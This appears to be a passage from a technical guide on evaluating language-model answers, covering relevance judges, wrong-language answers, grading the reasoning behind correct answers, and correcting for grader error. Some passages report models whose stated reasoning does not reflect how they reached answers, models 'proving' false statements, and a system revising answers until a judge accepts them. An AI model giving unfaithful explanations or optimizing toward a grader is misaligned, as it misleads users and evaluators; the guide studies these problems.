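The simplest way to measure relevance is to ask a person or a judge model whether the answer addresses the question. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) did this for questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, most of which ask for opinions and have no single correct answer. Five small open models wrote short answers. Three judge models, which saw only the question and the answer, rated each answer from 1 (off-topic) to 5 (addresses the question directly and completely).

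The researchers also had the judges rate the same answers paired with the wrong questions. This gives a floor for the score, because a useful judge should rate nearly all of these pairs as off-topic.

| Judge | Answer with its own question | Answer with another question |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.36 | 1.21 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.59 | 1.21 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 4.07 | 1.20 |

The test takes little effort and is worth running with any relevance score. It is easy to pass, though, because an answer to a random question is usually about something else. A judge could pass it and still miss an answer that starts well and then drifts off topic.

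The judges agreed closely with one another, at 0.898 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure probably overstates their agreement on difficult cases, because half the pairs were deliberate mismatches. Krishnappa and colleagues didn't compare the judges with human raters, and they had removed every question on which any model refused to answer or gave a disclaimer about being an AI. The five models also received similar ratings, perhaps because their answers were about equally relevant.

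#### Off-topic answers in an early system

A yes-or-no label is easier to interpret than a five-point rating, which mixes relevance with completeness. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used such a label in *Dr3* to study answers to questions that require facts from more than one document. They tested text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, with a system that split each question into smaller ones and searched Wikipedia. They labelled a sample of answers by hand and found that about a third of the wrong ones were off-topic.

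Two examples show the difference between wrong and off-topic answers. When asked for the year of an artist's birth, the system answered 1967 instead of 1997, which is wrong but on-topic. When asked which languages Sacagawea's son spoke, it answered "Edinburgh", which is off-topic because it isn't a language.

This definition of off-topic is strict. If a question asks which of two films had the older director, and the system names the director instead of the film, the answer counts as off-topic even though it concerns the right films. In the scheme above, this would be the wrong kind of answer, not unrelated text. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a third of the errors were rambling, and it is weak evidence about current models.

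The researchers traced 112 off-topic answers and found that 31% began when the model split the question into smaller ones, for example because it dropped a keyword. Another 62% began while it was working on the smaller questions, most often because the search hadn't found the right passage. Only 7% began when the model combined its results into a final answer. The final text alone may not show which step caused the problem.

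Gao and colleagues also built a judge from the same model. They prompted it to work out what kinds of answer were possible and then check whether the given answer was one of them. It wrongly flagged only 4 of 155 correct answers as off-topic, but it accepted 229 of 343 wrong answers as on-topic. Most wrong answers do address the question, so this isn't a fault in the judge, but it shows that a relevance score is a poor measure of accuracy.

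### Reconstructing the question from the answer

Relevance can also come from working backwards. The method in *Ragas* (2023), a set of metrics for systems that look up documents before answering, gives a language model only the answer and asks it to write $n$ questions that the answer might fit. A second program turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the mean cosine similarity between the original question $q$ and the reconstructed questions $q_i$:

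$$\text{relevance} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e(q) \cdot e(q_i)}{\lVert e(q) \rVert \, \lVert e(q_i) \rVert}$$

Here $e(q)$ is the embedding of $q$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and can fall as low as −1. According to the documentation of *ragR* (2026), a software package that uses this metric, a low score is a sign that an answer is off-topic, vague or incomplete.

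*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, points out that the score doesn't test whether the answer is correct. The Canberra question shows this, with one reconstructed question for each answer. The last two similarities are invented.

| Written answer | Reconstructed question | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | What is the capital of Australia? | 1.00 |
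| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | What is the capital of Australia? | 1.00 |
| "Australia's state capitals attract many tourists." | Which Australian cities attract many tourists? | 0.75 |
| "Canberra." | Where is the Australian National University? | 0.60 |

The wrong answer gets a perfect score because it repeats the question's wording. The sentence about tourists doesn't answer the question but scores well because it shares some of the question's vocabulary. "Canberra" is correct and relevant but scores lowest because one word isn't enough to recover the question. The method is useless for an answer that consists only of "B".

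Real answers can have the same problem. In an MMLU-Pro question that Chandak and colleagues reproduce, nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible process, and the model has to calculate the total change in entropy. The reference answer is zero, because the gas gains as much entropy as its surroundings lose. Gemma-3-27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. A question reconstructed from that answer would probably closely resemble the original, so the relevance score would be high.

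#### Masking shared vocabulary

In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the effect of shared vocabulary. They built 1,412 questions about natural hazards, such as how a wildfire might affect the electrical grid in a particular city. Even an answer that says nothing useful will mention the grid and the fire. They had a model replace terms like "electrical grid" with a general placeholder like "infrastructure" before reconstructing five questions from each answer.

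Masking should lower the scores of answers that only repeat the right words, but it can also hide a real error. If the question is about wildfires and the answer is about floods, replacing both words with "hazard" makes the answer look more relevant than it is. The researchers score details such as the hazard and the location separately, which is one reason to use the two scores together.

The relevance scores also depended on which model reconstructed the questions. When GPT-4o reconstructed them, GPT-4o's answers averaged 0.69 and Gemini 2.5's averaged 0.68. When Qwen3-8B did, Gemini's answers scored clearly higher, at 0.83 to GPT-4o's 0.73. GPT-4o's answers were more specific in the same study, so a higher relevance score may partly reflect more general answers.

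### Validating a judge model against people

Before using a judge model on a whole test, an evaluator should compare the model's labels with human labels on a sample. The people labeling should work blind, as described above, and should not see the judge's labels either.

Overall agreement is almost useless for uncommon labels. If 25 of 1,000 answers are off-topic, a judge that never uses the label is right 97.5% of the time. Precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of the judge's off-topic labels that are right, and recall is the share of off-topic answers it finds. Gao and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 92.77% of answers, with a precision of 83.76% and a recall of 85.21%.

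Precision can fall sharply when a judge is used on a test with fewer off-topic answers. In that study, people labelled about 23% of the answers off-topic. Together with the other figures, this implies that the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of on-topic answers. At the same error rates, it would find about 21 of the 25 off-topic answers among the 1,000 above. It would also flag about 48 of the other 975, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right.

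The sample also needs enough examples of the uncommon label. If a judge finds 21 of 25 off-topic answers, its recall is 84%, but the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 94%. A random sample may contain only a few off-topic answers, so the evaluator can add outputs that look suspicious. Those outputs shouldn't count towards the estimated rate of off-topic answers, because the evaluator didn't pick them at random.

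#### When a system uses the judge to improve

A judge can also become less reliable once a system starts using its verdicts. Gao and colleagues had their system revise each answer until the judge accepted it or the system ran out of revision steps. They then used both the judge and human experts to measure the share of off-topic answers.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 23.69% | 7.42% |
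| Experts | 23.09% | 10.24% |

Before revision, the judge and the experts found almost the same rate of off-topic answers. Afterwards, the judge found fewer than the experts did, so the improvement was 16.3 points by the judge's ratings but 12.9 by the experts'. The revisions did help, but some of the apparent gain came from answers that only the judge rated as on-topic. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the human check after any change that uses the judge's output.

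#### When people disagree

Human ratings aren't always a reliable standard. Shomee and colleagues had two people rate the relevance of 50 answers about natural hazards, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The automatic scores had correlations of 0.33 and 0.32 with the human ratings. The researchers conclude that their metrics are reasonable substitutes for human judgement because the metrics agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other.

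That seems too generous. When two people barely agree, their ratings are noisy, and a slightly higher correlation with noisy ratings doesn't show that a metric measures relevance well. The raters may have disagreed because the task was hard, since the answers were long and the questions had no single right answer. Narrower questions, such as whether the text names a city, should produce better agreement. If they don't, the labelling instructions need work before anyone tests a judge against the labels.

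### Answers in the wrong language

A model can give a relevant, correct answer in the wrong language for the prompt. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) tested eight open models on mathematics problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty. Each prompt included an instruction to think and answer in the language of the problem. Because the final answers were mathematical, a program could mark them correct regardless of the language of the surrounding text.

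The researchers measured answer-language consistency, which is the share of final answers in the requested language:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{\ell}_i = \ell_i\big]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the language requested for problem $i$, and $\hat{\ell}_i$ is the language a program detects in the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave these results as problem difficulty rose from low to medium.

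| Language | Accuracy, low | Accuracy, medium | Consistency, low | Consistency, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% | 50.9% | 98.1% | 0.5% |
| Swahili | 4.5% | 35.7% | 85.3% | 1.6% |

The model's accuracy was slightly higher on harder Bengali problems than on easier ones, but far fewer of its correct answers could be read by someone who reads only Bengali. At low difficulty, only 1.9% of the answers were in another language, so at least 45.6% must have been both correct and in Bengali. At medium difficulty, at most 0.5% could have been both.

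Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solved more problems by switching to a language in which it works better. This is plausible, especially for Swahili, where accuracy rose by 31 points. But the two levels contain different problems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the problems. A better test would have the model solve the same problems in both languages.

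The failure depends heavily on the model. Even on the hardest problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gave at least 90% of its answers in the requested language for all eight languages, although it never reasoned in Arabic when asked to. The researchers also let two smaller models reason in any language, but this didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still fell below 90% consistency in six of the eight languages on the hardest problems. The study covers only mathematics and open models with up to 30 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

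An English answer to a Bengali question can still address the question, so the relevance label won't show that the answer is in the wrong language. When a prompt specifies a language, length or format, the evaluator should add a separate label for it.

### A worked example with 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, records the first-token choice for each, and has people label the written answers blind. All the numbers here are invented.

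| First-token choice | Written answer | Items | Text correct? | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the same option and stays on topic | 560 | Yes | No |
| Correct | Gives the same option, then drifts | 60 | Yes | No |
| Correct | Gives another option | 50 | No | Yes |
| Correct | Gives no answer | 30 | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Gives the correct option | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Repeats the wrong choice | 220 | No | No |
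| Wrong | Is off-topic | 25 | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Gives no answer | 15 | No | Yes |

The top four rows add up to 700, so choice accuracy is 70%. The text is correct on 560 + 60 + 40 = 660 items, so text accuracy is 66%. The mismatch rate includes the items where the text is off-topic or gives no answer:

$$\frac{50 + 30 + 40 + 25 + 15}{1000} = \frac{160}{1000} = 16\%$$

The choice and the text disagree on 160 items, but their accuracy figures differ by only four points, or 40 items, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Only the choice was right on 80 items, and only the text was right on 40. On the remaining 40, both were wrong in different ways, which doesn't affect the difference.

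The accuracy figures alone barely constrain the mismatch rate. With 700 correct choices and 660 correct texts out of 1,000 items, the rate could be as low as 4%, if the text was right only where the choice was right and repeated the choice wherever the choice was wrong. It could be as high as 64%, if both were right on only 360 items, the smallest possible overlap.

To measure fidelity given a correct choice, the evaluator takes only the 700 items with correct choices and counts those whose text agrees, stays on topic and stops:

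$$\hat{f} = \frac{560}{700} = 80\%, \qquad \hat{f} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{f}\,(1 - \hat{f})}{700}} = 80\% \pm 3\%$$

The 95% interval is therefore about 77% to 83%. This figure doesn't reflect whether the reasoning supports the chosen option, because nobody has checked that yet. If the evaluator only cares whether the text gives the chosen option, the 60 answers that give it and then drift off topic also count, and the figure rises to 620 out of 700, or 89%. Neither accuracy nor the mismatch rate detects those 60 answers, so a report should state which definition it uses.

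The interval accounts for the limited number of questions but not for mistakes in the labels. If a judge model replaced the human labellers and wrongly marked 5% of the 560 good answers as off-topic, 532 would remain and the measured fidelity would be 76%, just outside the interval.

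## Checking the reasoning behind a correct answer

In the invented test of 1,000 questions above, 660 written answers were correct. Suppose the model also explained each of them. Some explanations will be sound, and others will contain mistakes that happened not to spoil the answer. The central measure is the share of correct answers whose reasoning is sound:

$$S = \frac{\text{correct answers with sound reasoning}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

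If 495 of the 660 explanations are sound, $S$ is 75%. Multiplying $S$ by the accuracy of 66% gives 49.5%, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly with sound reasoning. Both figures are worth reporting because a model that gets very few questions right can still have a high $S$.

### Three questions about an explanation

An evaluator needs separate tests to check whether the reasoning steps are sound, whether they lead to the stated answer, and whether the model used them to reach that answer.

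| Question | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are the steps sound? | Grade each step, or have an expert review the explanation | Whether the model used those steps |
| Do they lead to the stated answer? | Hide the answer and ask what the steps conclude | Whether the steps are true |
| Did they produce the answer? | Change the prompt or a step and see whether the answer changes to match | Whether the reasoning is any good |

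Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives an example of a correct answer with a bad explanation. A model is asked for 15% of 80, and its explanation multiplies 80 by 0.2 to get 12. Advani points out that the multiplier should be 0.15. The multiplication is also wrong, because 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model probably got 12 some other way. It may have remembered the answer, or worked it out properly and explained it badly. An unsound explanation therefore doesn't prove that the answer was a guess.

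Some questions also involve little reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues cite an MMLU question about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody can derive the term "appeal to ignorance" from the question, so a clumsy explanation is weak evidence about whether the model had learned the term.

The evaluator can change the numbers to find out whether the model guessed. If the model correctly finds 15% of 60, 140 and several other numbers, it isn't guessing, whatever reasoning it writes. It will answer 12 and 28 instead of 9 and 21 if it is actually multiplying by 0.2.

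#### Testing whether the explanation produced the answer

A common way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add a cue to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used six cues in training. These cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on an average of 35% of MMLU questions.

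They also used a more general test, in which a second model reads the explanation and predicts how the first model will answer a related question, such as which item has the least of something instead of the most. The second model also makes predictions from the original answer alone, and the difference in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped.

Neither test measures whether the reasoning is sound. "The professor chose B, so I choose B" may be a faithful account of a poor reason. Before special training, larger models in the study were no more faithful than smaller ones. The training improved the detection of cues by 35 points but predictions on general questions by only 2, and the gains didn't carry over to cues against an option. A capable model's stated reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

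### Ways to grade the reasoning

In step-by-step grading, the evaluator splits the explanation into steps, marks each one and combines the marks. This shows where the reasoning went wrong, but the result depends on how the marks are combined. An average lets several good steps outweigh one fatal error. A stricter rule accepts the explanation only if every step it relies on is sound. Steps the model tried and then dropped shouldn't lower the grade. For example, a rubric in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives full marks to a complete proof even if the text includes abandoned attempts.

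A model can produce sound steps but still fail to build a full argument. *ProofGap* (2026) tested whether models could fill a single gap in a formal proof. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each filled 87.9% of the gaps within eight attempts, but they proved only 21.4% and 13.9% of the full exercises, respectively. Some of this drop is expected because small failure rates add up over many steps, but a full proof also requires choosing the right steps and fitting them together.

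Hiding the final answer tests whether the reasoning supports it. The evaluator removes the answer, and a grader decides which option the remaining text supports or marks it as inconclusive. The evaluator must also remove any earlier sentence that states the answer, or the grader could copy it. Hiding the answer stops the grader from reading support for it into vague text, but doesn't test whether the steps are true. For example, "A country's capital is always its largest city, and Canberra is Australia's largest city" leads to the correct capital, although both statements are false.

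Expert review can find problems that neither method catches, such as a missing case, but it's slow, and experts disagree. Evaluators can also use it to test cheaper graders. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors. An evaluator can use the notes to check whether a grader rejected a solution for its real error or for something harmless.

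If an argument can be written in a formal language, a program can check it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple logical notation. Their checker allows small slips in notation and reports the first real error. This avoids disagreements between graders, but it wouldn't work for reasoning that can't be formalized in this way, such as an explanation of a skin rash.

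### Small models and the 0.8 threshold

Advani graded 10,734 reasoning traces, the steps a model writes on the way to its answer, step by step. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the traces while answering questions from ARC, GSM8K and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Each step scored 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani called a trace flawed if its average score was below 0.8. The table gives the share of correct answers with flawed traces.

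| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

By this measure, $S$ was only about 31% to 50%. In a sample of 1,000 flawed steps, calculation errors were the most common problem, followed by invented information and invalid inferences.

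#### How much depends on the threshold

The result depends on where the line is drawn, as some invented traces show.

| Trace | Average | Flawed below 0.7? | Flawed below 0.8? | Flawed below 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, one partly flawed | 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 steps, one partly flawed | 0.875 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 steps, one wrong | 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 steps, one wrong | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |
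| 10 steps, one wrong | 0.90 | No | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.8, a two-step solution with a small flaw counts as flawed, but a ten-step solution with a fatal error doesn't. Advani tested thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms. The paper reports the share of flawed traces only at 0.8, so it's unclear how much that share, 50% to 69%, would change at another threshold. The paper also calls these traces "fundamentally flawed", which seems too strong for a two-step solution with one minor problem.

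#### How much depends on the grader

The paper's main text says that GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each step on the three-level scale. But the appendix lists DeepSeek and newer Gemini models instead, and includes a prompt that allows only "Yes" or "No". If a partly flawed step gets 0 instead of 0.5, the four-step trace with one such step falls from 0.875 to 0.75 and is classed as flawed. The prompt also tells the grader to check whether a supplied context supports the step, so a sensible step based on general knowledge could fail.

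The judge models agreed fairly well with one another on 500 steps, scoring 0.657 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But models can share biases, and this figure doesn't measure agreement with people. The study is reasonable evidence that these small models often give faulty explanations for correct answers. It doesn't establish the exact rate, and it is weak evidence about larger or newer models.

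Advani also reports that giving the models relevant reference material improved their reasoning scores, while asking them to criticise their own reasoning usually lowered the scores. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the material for GSM8K and ARC came from worked breakdowns of the correct solutions, and the models could copy sound steps from it.

### Reasoning that fails to support its answer

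In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) used hidden-answer grading on about 65,000 traces from six models answering factual MMLU questions in six languages. They translated the non-English traces into English, removed the final answers, and had the model Llama 4 Scout infer which option each trace supported. A trace failed if the inferred option differed from the original model's answer. The table shows the range of failure rates across the six models.

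| Model's answer | English | Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6–2.0% | 0.7–2.7% | 6.3–8.9% |
| Wrong | 3.4–12.9% | 8.1–27.0% | 18.0–28.1% |

Across all answers, failures were at least twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts, a result the paper emphasises. Among correct answers alone, Korean has a much higher failure rate than English, while Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian are much closer to it. The difference in Korean could come from the models' reasoning or from the translation. The only translation check with published results covered 30 Spanish examples and found errors in two.

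These rates are far lower than Advani's, but the two studies measured different things. A trace with a false step could fail Advani's test and still pass the one in *Beg to Differ* if it pointed clearly to the chosen option.

The grading was also unreliable. The judge, Llama 4 Scout, matched human graders on only 62.5% of 24 validation items. In one published example, the trace contained an argument against option A, that African economies had grown, and then an argument for D, but the judge returned A. The researchers also kept only cases where the judge returned a letter from A to D. This would exclude traces the judge classed as inconclusive, so the published rates may be too low.

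### Expert review of medical explanations

Two older studies relied on human experts. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, 207 multiple-choice questions from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It chose the correct answer on 81.6% of them, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without outside help. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

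GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, in separate sections. Physicians found a flaw in at least one section for 35.5% of its correct answers, or about 60 of 169. Image descriptions were flawed most often, in 27.2% of correct answers, compared with 12.4% for reasoning and 8.9% for medical knowledge.

Some flaws were more serious than others. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. In another, it reached the right answer without properly ruling out a similar condition.

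The physicians saw the official answers and explanations, which should have helped them find errors but may also have made them less open to another valid explanation. One physician reviewed each of the nine specialties, and those who answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917. This fits the idea that weaker graders miss errors, but with only nine reviewers it is suggestive at best. When second reviewers graded 34 internal medicine cases, their agreement with the first, corrected for chance, was 0.698 for reasoning but only 0.470 for image descriptions.

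### Olympiad solutions

Mathematical proofs are a stricter test. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) covers 455 problems from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Seven evaluators graded the solutions. Each was a former national olympiad medallist or had completed or was working towards a relevant doctorate. Some problems had a definite final answer, so the answers could be compared with the reasoning behind them.

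| Model | Correct final answers | Fully correct solutions among these |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

In one example, the task was to find all functions that satisfy $f(x^2 - y^2) = x f(x) - y f(y)$. The model tried $f(x) = kx$, found that it worked and presented it as the solution. The answer is right, but the model never showed that no other function works, which is the hard part of the problem.

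The percentages probably rest on very few solutions. The paper gives no counts, but o1's figures fit 8 correct final answers on 26 problems, with one fully correct solution, and o3-mini's fit 2 fully correct solutions out of 14. If o1's count is right, one more sound solution would have doubled its rate to 25%, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 47%. The low rates are still striking, but the difference between 0% and 14.3% means little.

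#### Proofs by 2026 models

These results are now out of date. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on its proofs. On the 2026 contest, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. The contest has only six problems, and the scores are for whole proofs, not for the reasoning behind correct final answers. But if a model scores 98%, most of its arguments on those problems must have been sound.

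At the 2026 IMO, a system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) earned 30 of 42 points from the official graders, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used a stricter standard for the same contest, under which a proof missing any essential step earned no points. Claude Fable 5 still solved all six problems. Other models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

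A model that writes good proofs of true statements may still "prove" false ones, which could mislead a user who can't check the argument. *Beyond Benchmarks* also altered statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 71.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%.

### Correcting for grader error

Model graders still make mistakes that affect the scores. *Beyond Benchmarks* compared scores for the same 2026 proofs.

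| Author of the proofs | After human review | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

All three graders did well on nearly perfect proofs, but Gemini gave 19 points too many on the weakest set. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* also accepted weak proofs. All six of its submitted proofs passed its internal checks. The official graders gave four of them full marks and the other two a combined 2 out of 14 points.

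If the grader's error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound solutions that it passes. If $p$ is the true share of flawed solutions, the share flagged, $f$, is

$$f = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{f - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

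Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 30% of solutions. The estimated true rate is

$$p = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.80} = 25\%$$

The grader therefore flags 198 of the 660 correct answers at the start of this section, though only about 165 have flawed explanations. It wrongly flags about 50 of the about 495 sound explanations and misses 16 or 17 of the flawed ones.

The 25% estimate is sensitive to the grader's error rates. It falls to 20% if specificity is 85% instead of 90%, and rises to 29% if specificity is 95%. If the evaluator measured the grader on 100 flawed and 100 sound solutions, the 95% interval for the estimate is about 18% to 32%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small test of the grader, so labelling more solutions by hand would narrow the interval more than grading more outputs automatically.

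#### When the correction fails

A grader's results can't be corrected if it accepts correct and flawed solutions at similar rates. When Mahdavi and colleagues used o1 as a grader, it accepted 31% of correct solutions and 39% of flawed ones. Its sensitivity to flaws was therefore 61% and its specificity 31%, which makes the formula's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) negative and the estimate meaningless. DeepSeek R1 accepted 48% of correct solutions and 43% of flawed ones. Its denominator is only 0.05, so a one-point change in the share of solutions flagged would move the estimate by 20 points.

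The error rates also have to come from solutions like those being graded. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that one automatic grader recognised 91.67% of correct olympiad proofs but also passed 98 proofs that people had classed as almost correct. A grader that catches obvious nonsense can still miss subtle gaps, which may be more common in explanations that end in the right answer, so the evaluator should test the grader on solutions with correct answers. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that an automatic grader whose scores had a 0.93 correlation with human scores could be less accurate on proofs written by AI.

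Polished writing can mislead graders too. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its grader gave too much credit to sophisticated arguments without checking whether their conditions held. The grader's score was more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%. Such errors may cancel out in an average score but still put many proofs on the wrong side of a pass mark. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemma tended to give too much credit and DeepSeek too little, which was a reason to combine them in a majority vote.

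The definition of "flawed" has to stay the same throughout. On the olympiad scale from 0 to 7, a proof with a minor gap might get 6. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that also counting 6-point proofs as correct changed the measured accuracy of most graders. The pass mark also affects the models' results. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), models' university-level analysis proofs averaged about 0.88 out of 1, but fewer passed the strict mark of 0.9 than that average might suggest. Many scored around 0.75 because they looked plausible but contained a serious gap.

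### Whether sound reasoning matters if the answer is right

Someone could object that users need correct answers, not good explanations. A person who wants 15% of 80 needs the number 12, and a strange explanation does no harm if nobody reads it. This seems right when the answer is easy to check, as with a password that can be tried on a file. Grading explanations also costs money and introduces the grader's mistakes.

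The objection is weaker when the model will face new cases, because a method that gives the right answers on a test's limited set of questions may fail on others. The olympiad model that tried one function and stopped would give an incomplete answer to any problem with a second, less obvious solution. A model that relies on a shortcut in the options or wording can also fail once the wording changes.

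People also rely on explanations directly. A doctor may use GPT-4V's description of an image to decide what to examine next, so a wrong description could cause harm even if the diagnosis is right. A student may learn the 0.2 rule and apply it to the next problem. In mathematics, people often want the proof itself.

It is still unclear how well flawed reasoning predicts later mistakes. None of the studies of correct answers above retested the same models on new versions of the questions. An evaluator could do this by grading the explanation for each correct answer as sound or unsound, changing the details of each question, and comparing the two groups' accuracy on the new versions. If accuracy falls much further in the group with unsound explanations, the grades provide useful information that the original accuracy score does not. If it falls equally in both groups, users who only need the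 answer can probably ignore the grades.

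## Calculating the gap between generating and judging answers

A model that gives a right answer for a bad reason may not be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it can tell them apart, it could check its own work and discard the mistakes. The generation-discrimination gap compares the two abilities:

$$\text{gap} = J - G$$

$G$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and $J$ is its score for judging answers to the same questions. The gap is the difference between $G$ and $J$, and the choice of judging task can change it from large and positive to negative.

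### Setting up the comparison

A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Have the model answer every question several times, without options, and mark each answer against a reference.
2. For each question, pick one right answer and one wrong answer from those the model wrote.
3. Show the model one of these answers at a time in a new conversation, without the reference, and ask whether it is correct.
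4. Compare the model's judgements with the marks from step 1.
5. Save the results for each question as well as the totals.

The set needs equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because otherwise a model could score well by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

For some questions, the model's answers will be all correct or all wrong. The evaluator can take the missing answer from another model, but the other model's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the original model's. Dropping these questions avoids that problem but leaves mostly questions of medium difficulty, so the evaluator must then calculate $G$ on the same reduced set.

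### Correcting for guessing

A model can guess "yes" or "no" correctly half the time, but it will almost never guess an open answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig use the standard correction for this in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026):

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

A corrected score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These three invented results look quite different until the evaluator corrects them.

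| Task | Accuracy | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers | 60% | 0% | (0.60 − 0) / 1 = 0.6 |
| Choice among four options | 70% | 25% | (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6 |
| Yes/no judgements, balanced | 80% | 50% | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6 |

Without the correction, the model seems to judge answers 20 points better than it writes them. With it, there is no gap.

The correction assumes that a model either can identify the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. Partial knowledge breaks this assumption. Suppose a model can identify the answers to 40 of 100 questions and can rule out two of the four options on the other 60. It gets 40 + 30 = 70 right, so its corrected score is again 0.6, although it could identify only 40 answers outright. A wrong option that the model picks more often than chance lowers the corrected score and can push it below 0.

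The correction also doubles the random error. With 500 independent yes/no judgements, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The corrected score is twice the distance between the accuracy and the 50% expected by chance, so it is 0.6 ± 0.07.

#### When the correction reverses the gap

The correction changes the apparent result of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also recognise examples of the concept, write one to given specifications, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

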